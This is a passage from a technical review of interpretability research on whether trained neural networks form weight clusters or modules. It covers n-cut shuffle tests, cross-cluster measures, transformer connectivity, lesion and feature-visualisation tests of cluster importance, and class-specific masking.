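| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 7.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 0.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 1.4% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 1.1% |

ResNet-50 and Inception-V3 have low n-cuts, but shuffled copies of them have n-cuts almost as low. Filan and colleagues attribute Inception-V3's score to the modular parts built into its design. Depth probably matters too. If a plain chain of 48 layers has the same total weight between each neighbouring pair, cutting it into 12 blocks of four consecutive layers gives an n-cut of about 2.8, even though the blocks are only successive stages of the calculation.

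### What causes clustering

Filan and colleagues tested whether the many small weight updates made during training are enough to produce clusters by training perceptrons on pictures of random noise with random labels. With 60,000 of these pictures, the networks' accuracy stayed at the 10 percent expected from guessing. Their n-cuts before pruning averaged about 10.3, the same as for untrained networks. After pruning, the ten networks trained without dropout averaged 9.34 and their shuffled copies 9.33. None of the ten had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies, nor did any of the ten trained with dropout. Training for 1,000 passes instead of 20 made no difference.

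The team then made the task easier by using only 3,000 noise pictures, training for longer and showing the pictures in the same order each time. Ten networks without dropout memorised every label. Their average n-cut after pruning was 8.75, compared with 9.15 for the shuffled copies, and all ten passed the test. Dropout hindered memorising, so networks trained with it averaged only 21 percent accuracy, and six out of ten passed.

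Clusters therefore seem to appear when a network fits its training data, and weight updates alone don't produce them. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the easier task also used a different number of pictures and a different length of training. The networks that memorised noise pictures clustered even though those pictures have no blank corners, which eases the worry that the blank corners of MNIST pictures account for the digit networks' clusters.

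This result is also discouraging for anyone hoping to interpret a network's parts. Random labels don't correspond to any strokes or shapes that a network could learn to recognise, yet the networks that memorised them clustered about as strongly as the ones that learned digits. A perceptron can evidently have clusters without having learned anything a person would recognise.

Filan and colleagues also suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network can work independently. To test this, they squeezed two pictures side by side into one. In the "same" version, both halves showed the same class, and the network had to identify it. In the "different" version, the classes were random, and the network had to add their numbers and give the last digit of the sum, so a seven and an eight would give five. This second task should favour two separate recognisers whose results are combined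 near the output.

The networks mostly behaved as predicted. All 20 trained on different halves clustered more strongly than their shuffled copies, compared with 13 of the 20 trained on matching halves. After pruning, the average gap between the MNIST networks and their copies was 0.72 for different halves and 0.11 for matching ones. Support was weaker on the clothing pictures, where the gaps were 0.41 and 0.35 and, contrary to the prediction, the networks trained on different halves had the higher n-cut.

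For the small convolutional networks, the team put the two pictures in separate input channels, as if one were blue and the other green. The networks trained on different pictures again had slightly lower n-cuts, but only 4 of the 20 passed the shuffle test, compared with none of the 20 trained on matching pictures.

A task from algebra worked better. The network received two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and had to compute 512 polynomials at once. The polynomials are all the possible sums of nine terms:

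$$1,\; x,\; y,\; x^2,\; y^2,\; xy,\; x^2y,\; xy^2,\; x^2y^2$$

Each term appears in half of the polynomials, so it would make sense for a network to compute the terms separately and then combine them. Without regularisation, the pruned networks averaged 8.01 and their shuffled copies 9.30. All five pruned networks passed. The gap is about four times the one for pruned MNIST networks without dropout. Nobody checked whether the clusters matched the terms, so the experiment supports the idea only indirectly.

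Filan and colleagues combined MNIST digits with pictures of vertical white lines, which the network had to count. If each kind of picture had its own region of the network, the mixture should have produced lower n-cuts than either collection alone, but it did not. Without dropout, the average n-cut was 8.88 for digits, 7.36 for lines and 7.96 for a mixture in which every class included both. It rose to 8.26 when digits and lines had separate classes, which should have made specialising easier. The line pictures are artificial, and networks trained on them with dropout reached only 30 percent accuracy on new examples, so this is a poor test. Still, they conclude that no simple theory predicts which data produce clusters.

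The effect of dropout may have a more general explanation. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025), networks trained with noise added to each neuron's output developed modular connections when the noise grew with the neuron's activation, but not when the noise level was constant. Dropout also disturbs active neurons more, since switching off a neuron whose activation is zero changes nothing. The two findings are consistent, but that doesn't establish that they share a mechanism.

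### Significant clusters can be weak

A low p-value does not mean that the clusters are well separated. ResNet-50's n-cut is dozens of standard deviations below the average for its shuffled copies, but only 1.4 percent lower. The gap for ResNet-18 is about ten times as large but only two standard deviations, because its shuffled copies vary much more.

Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leaves it, which is a better indication of how strongly a network clusters. When Filan and colleagues divided pruned MNIST perceptrons into ten clusters, the n-cut averaged 7.14 without dropout and 6.69 with it, so an average of 71 percent and 67 percent of a cluster's weight left it. The figure was 9 percent in the tidy six-neuron network worked through earlier.

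An even random division into ten clusters would leave 90 percent of the weight between clusters. The algorithm lowers this to 67 percent in the dropout networks and 74 percent in the shuffled copies. So about 16 points of the 23-point improvement come from features that shuffling preserves, such as the number of zeros, and only about 7 come from how training arranged the weights. Without dropout, the arrangement contributes less than 3 points.

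The unpruned networks, which are closer to what most people train, clustered even more weakly. With 12 clusters, about 84 percent of the average cluster's weight went to other clusters in the MNIST networks trained without dropout, compared with 85 percent in their shuffled copies. Those networks passed the test five times out of five.

Well-separated clusters can also fail the shuffle test. When the pruned perceptrons were divided into just two clusters, only about 16 percent of the weight left the average cluster, the lowest share in the perceptron experiments. Yet none of those networks passed the test, probably because the algorithm was only separating early layers from late ones. Filan and colleagues conjecture that their findings hold for any number of clusters that isn't too small or too close to the number of neurons.

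### Why others call the same kind of network entangled

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, came to a conclusion that sounds like the reverse of Filan's. They wanted clusters that a person could study in isolation, and found that ordinary trained networks have "highly enmeshed" ones. Their method takes one weight matrix at a time and sorts both its input neurons and its output neurons into $k$ clusters. The score is the share of the squared weight that stays inside clusters:

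$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j\ \text{in the same cluster}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}$$

A perfectly separated layer has a $C$ of 1. If the clusters are equal in size and unrelated to the weights, $C$ is about $1/k$. Squaring the weights makes large ones count for more and stops positive and negative ones from cancelling.

For a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, $C$ was about 0.6 with two clusters, where chance is 0.5, and it fell as the number of clusters rose. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, had already reported 0.6 using the weights without squaring them. They described trained networks as "highly unclusterable". The 2025 study also measured Pythia-70m, a small language model, before any attempt to make it modular:

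| Clusters | $C$ | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.601 | 0.500 |
| 4 | 0.240 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.211 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.161 | 0.167 |
| 8 | 0.120 | 0.125 |

With four or more clusters, the method did no better than a random division. Filan's networks appear much more clustered on a comparable scale. In the pruned MNIST perceptrons with four clusters, 50 to 54 percent of the weight stayed inside the average cluster, compared with 49 percent in their shuffled copies. Unlike a cluster within a single weight matrix, one that spans several layers can keep a lot of weight inside just by containing whole layers.

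The two groups disagree more about what counts as clusterable than about the networks themselves. Filan and colleagues show that training arranges weights into groups more than chance would. Golechha and colleagues require groups so weakly connected that a person can study one and ignore the rest of the network. Filan's perceptrons also fail that standard, because when they are divided into ten clusters, two-thirds or more of the average cluster's connection weight goes to other clusters.

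The numbers from Golechha and colleagues also have problems. Their published algorithm groups a layer's input neurons and output neurons in separate runs of k-means, and it lists no step for matching input groups to output groups. If their code doesn't match them either, $C$ would tend towards chance even in a layer with obvious clusters. The chance level of $1/k$ also assumes clusters of equal size. With two clusters that split both sides of a layer 72 to 28, perfectly even weights would give a $C$ of about 0.6 rather than 0.5. I trust their general conclusion more than their numbers, mainly because Filan's measurements support it.

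### Transformers

Few people have measured weight clustering in transformers. Apart from the polynomial task, Filan's experiments cover only image classifiers, and nobody seems to have repeated the whole-network shuffle test on a large language model. One obstacle is that neurons in different layers of a transformer have no direct connections. Each layer adds its output to a shared vector, the residual stream, and later layers read from it. The strength of a link between two neurons therefore depends on how well the output direction of one aligns with the input direction of the other.

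Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, calculates these links from the weights of seven models in the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families. For a component that writes to the stream with matrix $W$ and one that reads from it with matrix $R$, the strength of the link is

$$\frac{\lVert RW \rVert}{\lVert R \rVert\,\lVert W \rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is between 0 and 1. If the directions are random, its square averages $1/d$, where $d$ is the length of the residual stream (768 in the smallest GPT-2 model).

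Wang found that 70 to 89 percent of pairs of attention heads differ clearly from chance. Some pairs are strongly linked and others have directions that overlap less than chance would predict, whereas a model with random weights stays at the chance level. The heads also form communities, one of which contains all five of the "induction heads", which let the model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. This is good evidence that training organises the connections between heads. But Wang's communities are groups of heads, so the result doesn't show whether the far more numerous neurons also form clusters. Wang knew of only one earlier study that tried to survey a whole transformer from its weights, and it left out neurons.

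*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) examines neurons in a language model with a modified transformer design, and reports that a graph with positive modularity appears in the weight matrices during training. A few neurons in this graph have far more connections than the rest, and when plotted, the strongest connections appear to form a dense core with a sparse periphery. This structure is quite different from a set of separate modules, and the model's unusual design makes the result hard to generalise to standard transformers.

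Most recent work on large models groups units by their behaviour instead. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) connected positions in the residual stream whose activations rise and fall together, using Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They found between 6 and 87 communities per layer. OLMo had communities before training, when its weights were random, and these already matched how each layer passes on small changes better than random groups did. Some of the structure therefore comes from the architecture, and someone who studied only the trained model could easily mistake it for something the model had learned.

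In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) grouped neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that repeatedly influenced the same predictions across ten million pieces of text. They found thousands of small groups, including one with six neurons that helps the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". The method does not test whether the neurons in a group have strong weights between them, so these groups may or may not be clusters in Filan's sense.

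## Testing whether a cluster does identifiable work

Even weak clusters would help someone studying a network if each did a distinct job. Hod and colleagues looked for signs of this in image classifiers, using automated tests that didn't require a person to inspect neurons. They started from an ideal modular network, in which good performance requires every subtask, only one group of neurons carries out each subtask, and each group carries out only one. Removing a group from such a network should greatly reduce performance, because no other group can take over. They called this property importance. The neurons in a group should also respond to related things, which they called coherence.

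### Subclusters and random groups

Hod and colleagues used spectral clustering to divide small and medium-sized networks into 16 clusters, and networks trained on ImageNet into 32. They then split each cluster by layer, so a cluster with 10 neurons in the second layer and 15 in the third becomes two subclusters, which they tested separately. They therefore never removed a pathway through several layers as a single unit, although many modules might be such pathways.

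For each subcluster, the team drew 19 random groups with the same number of neurons from the same layer. They matched size and layer because removing 50 neurons usually does more damage than removing five, and some layers are more sensitive than others. They skipped subclusters that had only one neuron or filled a whole layer.

To measure importance, they set all the weights into and out of a subcluster's neurons to zero and ran the network on test pictures. If accuracy falls from 98 percent to 95 percent, the subcluster's importance is three points. (They also compared the losses for different output classes.)

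To measure coherence, they used feature visualisation, in which a computer creates a picture that activates chosen neurons as strongly as possible. Over 100 steps, it adjusts the pixels of a picture $x$ to increase

$$S(x) = \sum_{j \in c} |z_j(x)|$$

where $z_j$ is the value of neuron $j$ in subcluster $c$ before the ReLU. For a convolutional channel, $|z_j|$ stands for the sum of the absolute values at all positions. The final value of $S$ is the visualisation score. If one picture can strongly activate the whole group, its neurons may be detecting related features.

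The team also gave the finished picture to the network and measured the entropy of its output probabilities, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$. With ten classes, the entropy is zero if the network assigns all the probability to one class and about 2.3 if it assigns equal probability to all ten. Low entropy suggests that the neurons in the subcluster favour the same class.

### Two ways to summarise the comparison

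The first summary, the Fisher statistic, uses only ranks. Each subcluster gets a rank $r_i$ from 1 to 20 among itself and its 19 random groups, with 1 for the most important or coherent. Hod and colleagues turn the rank into a percentile in the middle of its twentieth of the scale and average the negative logarithms over all $n$ subclusters:

$$p_i = \frac{r_i - 0.5}{20}, \qquad F = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

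A subcluster in first place contributes 3.69 to the average, one in tenth place 0.74, and one in last place 0.03. If all ranks are equally likely, $F$ averages 0.98. A high $F$ means that unusually many subclusters rank near the top. The team calculated a p-value from how far $F$ exceeded the chance level.

The second summary, the effect measure, uses the size of the difference. If $x_i$ is the damage from removing a subcluster and $\mu_i$ is the average damage from removing its random groups, the effect measure is

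$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2x_i}{x_i + \mu_i}$$

A subcluster contributes 0 if it does no damage, 1 if it does as much damage as its average random group, and never more than 2. An effect of 1.05 corresponds to about 10 percent more damage than the average random group. The same formula applies to visualisation scores and entropy, although lower entropy means more coherence.

The two summaries can conflict. Hod and colleagues trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and clustered each whole network by its weights. For accuracy loss, the Fisher statistic was 1.50, well above chance, but the effect measure was only 0.68. Their explanation is that a few subclusters matter a lot, while the typical one matters only as much as an average random group, or less.

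This can happen, for example, in a made-up layer of eight neurons where removing any of four strong neurons lowers accuracy by two points and removing any of the four weak ones has no effect. A clustering algorithm puts the strong neurons in one subcluster and the weak ones in another. Removing the strong subcluster lowers accuracy by eight points and removing the weak one has no effect, while removing a random group of four lowers it by four points on average. The strong subcluster will usually rank first and the weak one last, which gives a Fisher statistic of 1.86. The effect measure is the average of 1.33 and 0, or 0.67.

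The effect is 0.67 even though the two subclusters do exactly as much damage on average as random groups. The formula limits how much a very damaging subcluster can raise the result, so uneven damage lowers it. Random groups of four from this layer would average 0.96, so 1 is a slightly strict benchmark.

The clustering in this example only sorts neurons by how much they matter, so the strong neurons need not have anything in common except their strength. The numbers still resemble those for the CIFAR-10 networks.

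### Results

The table gives the results for clustering whole networks. The perceptron, small convolutional network and CIFAR-10 rows each combine results from five networks, and each ImageNet row describes one network that other researchers trained.

| Network | Edges from | Accuracy loss: Fisher | Accuracy loss: effect | Visualisation: Fisher | Visualisation: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | weights | 2.13 | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
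| Perceptron, MNIST | activations | 1.46 | 0.88 | 1.34 | 1.02 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | weights | 1.29 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | activations | 1.73 | 1.08 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | weights | 1.50 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.87 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | activations | 1.40 | 0.93 | 2.34 | 1.33 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | weights | 2.54 | 1.21 | 1.72 | 1.04 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | activations | 1.89 | 1.13 | 1.82 | 1.07 |
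| VGG-19, ImageNet | weights | – | – | 1.91 | 1.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | activations | – | – | 1.87 | 1.05 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | weights | 1.42 | 0.93 | – | – |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | activations | 1.30 | 0.98 | – | – |

Hod and colleagues also clustered each layer separately, which gave 20 combinations of network and method for each test. The Fisher statistic for accuracy loss was significantly above chance in 19 of them, so clustering reliably finds some unusually important groups. But the effect measure was above 1 in only seven of the 20, four of them from VGG-16.

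Importance doesn't rise or fall steadily with network size. VGG-16 has the strongest results, but ResNet-18, trained on the same photographs, has some of the weakest. The gap between the two summaries also depends on the number of clusters. When the team used weights to divide the CIFAR-10 networks into eight clusters instead of 16, the Fisher statistic for accuracy loss rose to 1.85 and the effect measure to 0.91.

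The visualisation scores were significant in 15 of the 20 combinations. All four methods failed on the small convolutional networks. In the perceptrons and ImageNet networks, the advantage over random groups was consistent but modest, with effects between 1.00 and 1.10.

Activation-based clusters did far better than weight-based ones in the CIFAR-10 networks. Their Fisher statistics were 2.34 for the whole network and 2.67 for separate layers, compared with 1.46 and 1.00 for weight-based clusters. The effects of 1.33 and 1.38 mean a score roughly twice that of a random group. But in the ImageNet networks, weight-based clusters scored about as well in VGG-16 and slightly better in VGG-19. Finding groups that respond together therefore doesn't always require data about a network's activity.

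Output entropy gave little support for coherence. At most four of the 20 combinations were significant, and the network was usually no more confident about a class when shown pictures that strongly activated a subcluster than when shown pictures that strongly activated a random group.

Casper, Hod and colleagues (2022) summarised the work in *Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* by describing image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized", which overstates these results. Hod and colleagues more accurately recommended the tests as a way to find groups that deserve closer study.

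### Importance without a job

A subcluster may be important simply because its neurons have strong connections. The clustering uses the sizes of the weights, so it could separate strongly connected neurons from weakly connected ones, as in the eight-neuron layer. The random groups match each subcluster's size and layer but not its total connection weight, so the comparison can't rule out this explanation.

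*Deep Neural Networks as Complex Networks* (2022) gives a reason to expect such an effect. A neuron with unusually large total weight passes on a stronger signal than others in its layer, so it may carry much of the information for the task, while a neuron with a weak signal may be dispensable. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports that removing a single neuron usually has little effect on accuracy, so a few influential neurons could account for most of a subcluster's importance.

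The size of a single weight is only a rough guide to its importance, though large weights matter greatly as a group. In *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ranked individual weights by size and by how much accuracy changed when they removed each one. The top tenths of the two rankings shared at most about 25 percent of their weights, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance. Some types of disturbance reduced accuracy by 45 to 80 percent when applied to the largest tenth all at once, compared with 3 to 7 percent for random weights. The experiment tested single connections rather than whole neurons, so it is only indirect evidence about subclusters.

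The results for the small convolutional networks strengthen the suspicion. Filan and colleagues found that networks of this design rarely cluster better than their shuffled copies, but the weight-based subclusters from whole-network clustering still had a significant Fisher statistic of 1.29 for accuracy loss. Evidently a network doesn't need unusually separate clusters to pass the importance test.

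Sorting by strength less easily explains VGG-16's effect measure of 1.21. If strong neurons collect in one subcluster, weak ones must collect in another, which usually pulls the measure below 1. Sorting could still produce this result if the strong neurons formed many small subclusters and the weak ones a few large ones. Random groups matched for total connection weight as well as size would be a much better control.

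Duplicate neurons are another possible explanation. If several neurons do nearly the same thing, removing one has little effect because the others remain, but removing them all can noticeably hurt the network's performance. Clustering tends to group such neurons, so their subcluster would look important and coherent even if its function were trivial.

Hod and colleagues gave two arguments against duplicates as an explanation for the scores. The first is that clustering by activations should find duplicates more easily than clustering by weights, yet it did not reliably give higher scores. This is reasonable for most of the networks. On CIFAR-10, however, activation-based clusters had a large advantage, as duplicates would produce, and those networks were trained with dropout, which encourages duplicates. For the second argument, they compared these networks with others trained without dropout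 or L2 regularisation. But in both the paper and Filan's dissertation, the printed results for the unregularised networks are the same for lesions as for visualisation. At least one set must be a mistake, so this comparison can't settle whether duplicates explain the scores.

The importance test can also miss groups that perform a subtask. If two groups can each perform the same one, removing either may do no damage. The test may also miss a specialised group because it affects too few pictures. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so removing a group that the network needs for only one of them can lower overall accuracy by at most about 0.1 percentage points. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes earlier lesion experiments in which neurons for general features affected overall accuracy more than neurons for particular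 classes did.

### Coherence without a shared job

The weight-based graph of a perceptron or plain convolutional network has no edges within a layer, so neurons in the same layer end up in the same cluster through their connections to the same neurons in the layers before or after. Some subclusters will therefore contain neurons with similar inputs, which makes it easier for one image to activate the whole subcluster.

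Suppose four neurons in the first layer each have an incoming weight vector of length 1, and the picture is also a vector of length 1. If all four have the same weights, the best picture gives each neuron an activation of 1, for a total score of 4. If their weight vectors are perpendicular, the best picture gives each neuron an activation of only 0.5, for a total of 2. The first group scores twice as high whether or not the rest of the network uses its four neurons for the same purpose.

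In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording distinguish upstream similarity, where neurons respond alike to changes in the input, from downstream similarity, where they have similar effects on the output. The visualisation score concerns only upstream similarity. A lesion affects the output, but the total loss of accuracy doesn't show whether the neurons in the group contributed to the same thing.

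The circularity is greater for activation-based clusters. The clustering groups neurons whose values before the ReLU rise and fall together across real pictures, and the visualisation then searches for one picture that makes those same values large. Because the clustering has already selected for something similar, a high score is weaker evidence than it seems. A high score is still not guaranteed, since the effect was below 1 in the small convolutional networks.

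The visualisation score also depends on the scale of each neuron, so the rescaling that can change a network's n-cut without changing its answers can change this score too. A group of neurons with large values can therefore beat random groups without responding to anything in common. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) avoids this problem in a language model for code by measuring each neuron's response in units of its usual spread. The visualisation score could use the same correction.

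Finally, the score counts strongly negative values as well as positive ones. A picture could score highly by driving half of the neurons far below zero, where the ReLU would set their outputs to zero. That may still suggest that the neurons respond to related features, but it doesn't show that they would all be active together.

### Naming the job

Neither test identifies what a subcluster does. Hod and colleagues came closest with the perceptrons that add two digits printed side by side. They coloured each pixel by how strongly it correlated with the neurons in a first-layer cluster, and found that almost every cluster depended mainly on one half of the picture. Random groups of neurons were much less one-sided. A person can understand this split, but for clusters found from the weights it partly reflects shared inputs again, because first-layer neurons connect directly to the pixels.

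A stronger test predicts what should go wrong when a particular group is missing. *ADAG* (2026) automatically labels clusters of neurons in a language model and then switches the clusters off. For one prompt, the model answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5 percent. Without the cluster labelled as helping to produce the first token of a capital city, the answer became "Texas", at 93.4 percent. Without the cluster for Dallas and Texas, the probability of "Austin" fell to 52.7 percent and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1 percent. Removing most clusters had little effect, but removing either of these two shifted the probabilities in a way that fits the cluster's label. The system groups neurons by their influence on particular prompts, so the result supports this kind of testing but not clustering by weights.

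Olah and colleagues found circuits by hand in InceptionV1 that have much clearer functions than the clusters. They worked in the opposite order from the clustering studies. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah describes first understanding the neurons and then the weights that connect them.

In the best-known example, the network's car detector takes input from neurons that detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Each connection is a small grid of weights that shows where in the picture each part should be, with windows above wheels. An experiment could disprove this explanation. If it is right, swapping the top and bottom of the relevant grids should produce a neuron that responds more strongly to upside-down cars than to upright ones.

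The swap would not change a clustering algorithm's result, because the graph records only the total size of the weights in each grid. The visualisation test does not use the content of the pictures it creates either, as Hod and colleagues kept only the score and the network's confidence. Olah and colleagues, by contrast, used such pictures to form an idea of what a neuron detects, then checked the idea against real photographs, artificial images and the neuron's connections.

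Discarding the signs of the weights can also be a problem, as another circuit in InceptionV1 shows. The network has one pathway for dog heads that face left and another for dog heads that face right. The two run in parallel over three layers, inhibiting each other at each step, and then join in neurons that respond to both directions. A person would naturally describe them as two parts with opposite jobs. However, the clustering graph treats a strong inhibitory weight the same as a strong excitatory one, so the inhibition would make the two pathways more likely to be grouped in the same cluster.

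The hand-found circuits lack the evidence that clustering gives of separation from the rest of the network. Olah and colleagues chose which neurons and connections to follow, and did not measure how much of a circuit's connection weight goes to neurons outside it. The subcluster tests did not include InceptionV1, so they don't show whether its car circuit would fall within one cluster. It might not, because the car detector feeds into neurons that mainly detect dogs.

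## Whether clusters specialise in particular output classes

The most obvious way for clusters in an image classifier to specialise is by output class. A digit network, for example, might have one group of neurons for threes and another for sevens. Hod and colleagues tested for this by checking whether removing a subcluster reduces performance on some classes much more than on others.

### The class-range test

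The lesion is the same as in the importance test, but accuracy is measured separately for each class. If removing subcluster $c$ lowers accuracy on class $i$ by $\Delta_i(c)$, the class range is the largest loss minus the smallest:

$$R(c) = \max_i \Delta_i(c) - \min_i \Delta_i(c)$$

A hypothetical network sorts pictures into cats, dogs and ships and gets 90 percent of each right. The table shows its accuracy after each of two lesions.

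| Neurons removed | Cats | Dogs | Ships | Class range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subcluster | 60% | 85% | 88% | 30 − 2 = 28 |
| A random group of the same size | 79% | 78% | 76% | 14 − 11 = 3 |

Both lesions cause an overall drop of about 12 points, so the importance test doesn't separate them. Their class ranges differ, however, because most of the damage from lesioning the subcluster falls on cats. The effect measure is above 1 when subclusters typically score higher than random groups. If the random groups have an average range of 3, this subcluster contributes 1.81 to the measure. If the two ranges were swapped, it would contribute 0.19.

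### Clusters spread their damage evenly

The table shows the results for clustering whole networks. A Fisher statistic above the chance level of 0.98 means unusually many subclusters rank near the top for class range.

| Network | Edges from | Fisher | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | weights | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Perceptron, MNIST | activations | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | weights | 0.84 | 0.53 |
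| Small convolutional, MNIST | activations | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | weights | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | activations | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | weights | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | activations | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | weights | 1.13 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | activations | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The effect measure is below 1 in every row and in the ten further combinations where each layer was clustered separately. Removing a typical subcluster therefore damages the classes more evenly than removing random neurons does. This is a stronger result than finding no specialisation, because clusters unrelated to the classes should score about the same as random groups.

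The clearest case is VGG-16, where removing a subcluster usually does more total damage than removing a random group of neurons, but the damage varies less between classes. The effect of 0.79 for class range means that the range is about two-thirds as large as for random groups. This may be because clustering puts strongly connected neurons together, and these may serve many classes.

The exception is VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10. With weight-based clusters, their Fisher statistic was 2.12 for whole networks and 1.27 for separate layers, the only two significant results out of 20. The effect measure for the whole networks was 0.41, so most subclusters had very small ranges while a few had unusually large ones. The pattern also appeared with eight and twelve clusters. It suggests that a few clusters in these networks may be class-specific.

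Hod and colleagues ran the visualisation tests on VGG-19 but report no lesion results for it. They also report none for ResNet-50, which they list among their networks. They tested no transformers.

### Problems with the range

A large range can come from severe damage rather than specialisation. The CIFAR-10 networks classify about 85 percent of pictures correctly. If removing a subcluster made one of them label every picture a ship, accuracy would rise by about 15 points on ships and fall by about 85 on every other class, giving a range of about 100. The subcluster would look highly class-specific even if every class depended on it equally. A few subclusters like this could produce the Fisher statistic of 2.12, and in the importance test, removing certain subclusters did severely damage these networks.

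A group whose removal changes nothing has a range of zero. The typical weight-based subcluster in the CIFAR-10 networks did less damage than a random group, which partly explains its small range. Dividing the range by the average loss would remove some of this dependence. In VGG-16, the subclusters' ranges would still be smaller after this division, because the subclusters did more damage than random groups and already had smaller ranges.

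Redundancy can hide class specialisation, just as it can hide importance. The published class-range effects are all close to 1 for CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout or L2 regularisation. These networks should have fewer duplicate neurons, so the result would fit this explanation, but the figures belong to the doubtful set for unregularised networks and can't show whether it is correct.

For the MNIST networks, which already get 98 or 99 percent of new digits right, the problem is instead that accuracy can hide a lesion's effect. A lesion could greatly weaken the evidence for threes without changing many answers, as long as "three" still scored highest. With roughly 1,000 test pictures per digit, a class range of 0.3 percentage points can reflect a difference of three pictures. Measuring the change in the probability of the correct answer would be more sensitive.

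ImageNet has so many classes that chance alone produces a wide range of accuracy drops across them. Its standard evaluation set has 50 pictures per class, so each picture accounts for two percentage points of a class's accuracy. Suppose a lesion removes two correct answers per class on average, distributed at random. Among 1,000 classes, the worst-affected would usually lose seven or eight correct answers and many would lose none, a range of about 15 points. A subcluster whose removal really lowered one class's accuracy by 15 points could therefore easily go unnoticed.

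With only 32 clusters, the ImageNet networks could not have had one for each class. Clusters could still have specialised in broad groups such as dogs or vehicles, and the range would be large for those too, since it depends only on the most and least damaged classes. The smaller networks had 16 clusters for ten classes, enough for one per class. But many of their subclusters are in early layers, where neurons mostly detect edges and textures that might help identify any class.

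None of these problems readily explains why the clusters' ranges were smaller than those of random groups, since the random groups were tested on the same classes and pictures. However, the problems could cause the test to miss a modest amount of class specialisation.

### Searching for the weights behind one class

A more direct approach starts with a class and looks for the weights that serve it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber did this in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, using a learned mask that keeps some weights and deletes the rest. They first train the network normally and freeze its weights. Each weight $w_i$ then gets an adjustable number $l_i$ that sets its probability of being kept:

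$$w_i' = b_i w_i, \qquad P(b_i = 1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-l_i}}$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if the mask keeps the weight and 0 if it deletes it. All the probabilities start at 0.9. At each step, the procedure draws a random mask, runs the masked network on a chosen subtask and adjusts the $l_i$ to reduce the error. A penalty proportional to the sum of the $l_i$ lowers the probabilities, so a weight is kept only if the subtask depends on it. The final mask keeps every weight whose probability is above one half. The mask can't rescale a weight, which limits how much it can change what the network computes.

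The CIFAR-10 experiment used one control mask trained on all ten classes and ten more masks, each trained with one class left out. A mask trained without airplanes, for example, should delete the weights used only to recognise airplanes. The output layer always used the control mask, so the "airplane" output kept its connections and any loss of performance would come from the layers that detect features.

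Deleting the weights specific to one class from a small convolutional network reduced accuracy on that class by 40 to 60 percent and hardly changed accuracy on the others. The drop was roughly 30 to 40 percent smaller without dropout. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, the drop was close to 100 percent. When the weights specific to airplanes were deleted, airplanes were mostly labelled as birds or ships, which also often have a blue background. Deleting the weights specific to cats improved accuracy on dogs, and vice versa.

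This result can be reconciled with the class-range results because the training objective rewards masks that suppress the missing class. The nine-class data contain no airplanes, so any probability assigned to "airplane" counts as an error, and the mask can reduce that error by deleting weights that favour airplanes. The small effect on other classes shows that the network can classify them without those weights, but not that ordinary training had dedicated the weights to airplanes.

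A mask might also create a new function instead of finding an existing one, since other researchers have got useful results from untrained networks by choosing which random weights to keep. Csordás and colleagues tested this by masking only the early layers or only the late ones. In nearly all cases, the masked half still worked well with the unmasked half, so masking probably left the computation much the same. The masks were also stable. In a network without dropout, two masks trained separately on the same pair of classes overlapped by 93 percent on average.

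However, finding one set of weights that does a job doesn't rule out others. In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, then deleted the hidden-layer weights that a mask had selected for one of the sums. When they left the input and output layers intact, the networks still got around 90 percent of those sums right, apparently because other weights could also do the addition.

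### Cutting a network into one module per class

Pan and Rajan (2020), in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules*, approached the problem as software engineers, aiming to extract the part of one network that recognises a five and reuse it in another without retraining. They worked with 16 small perceptrons, each of which sorts digits, letters, clothing or Japanese characters into ten classes.

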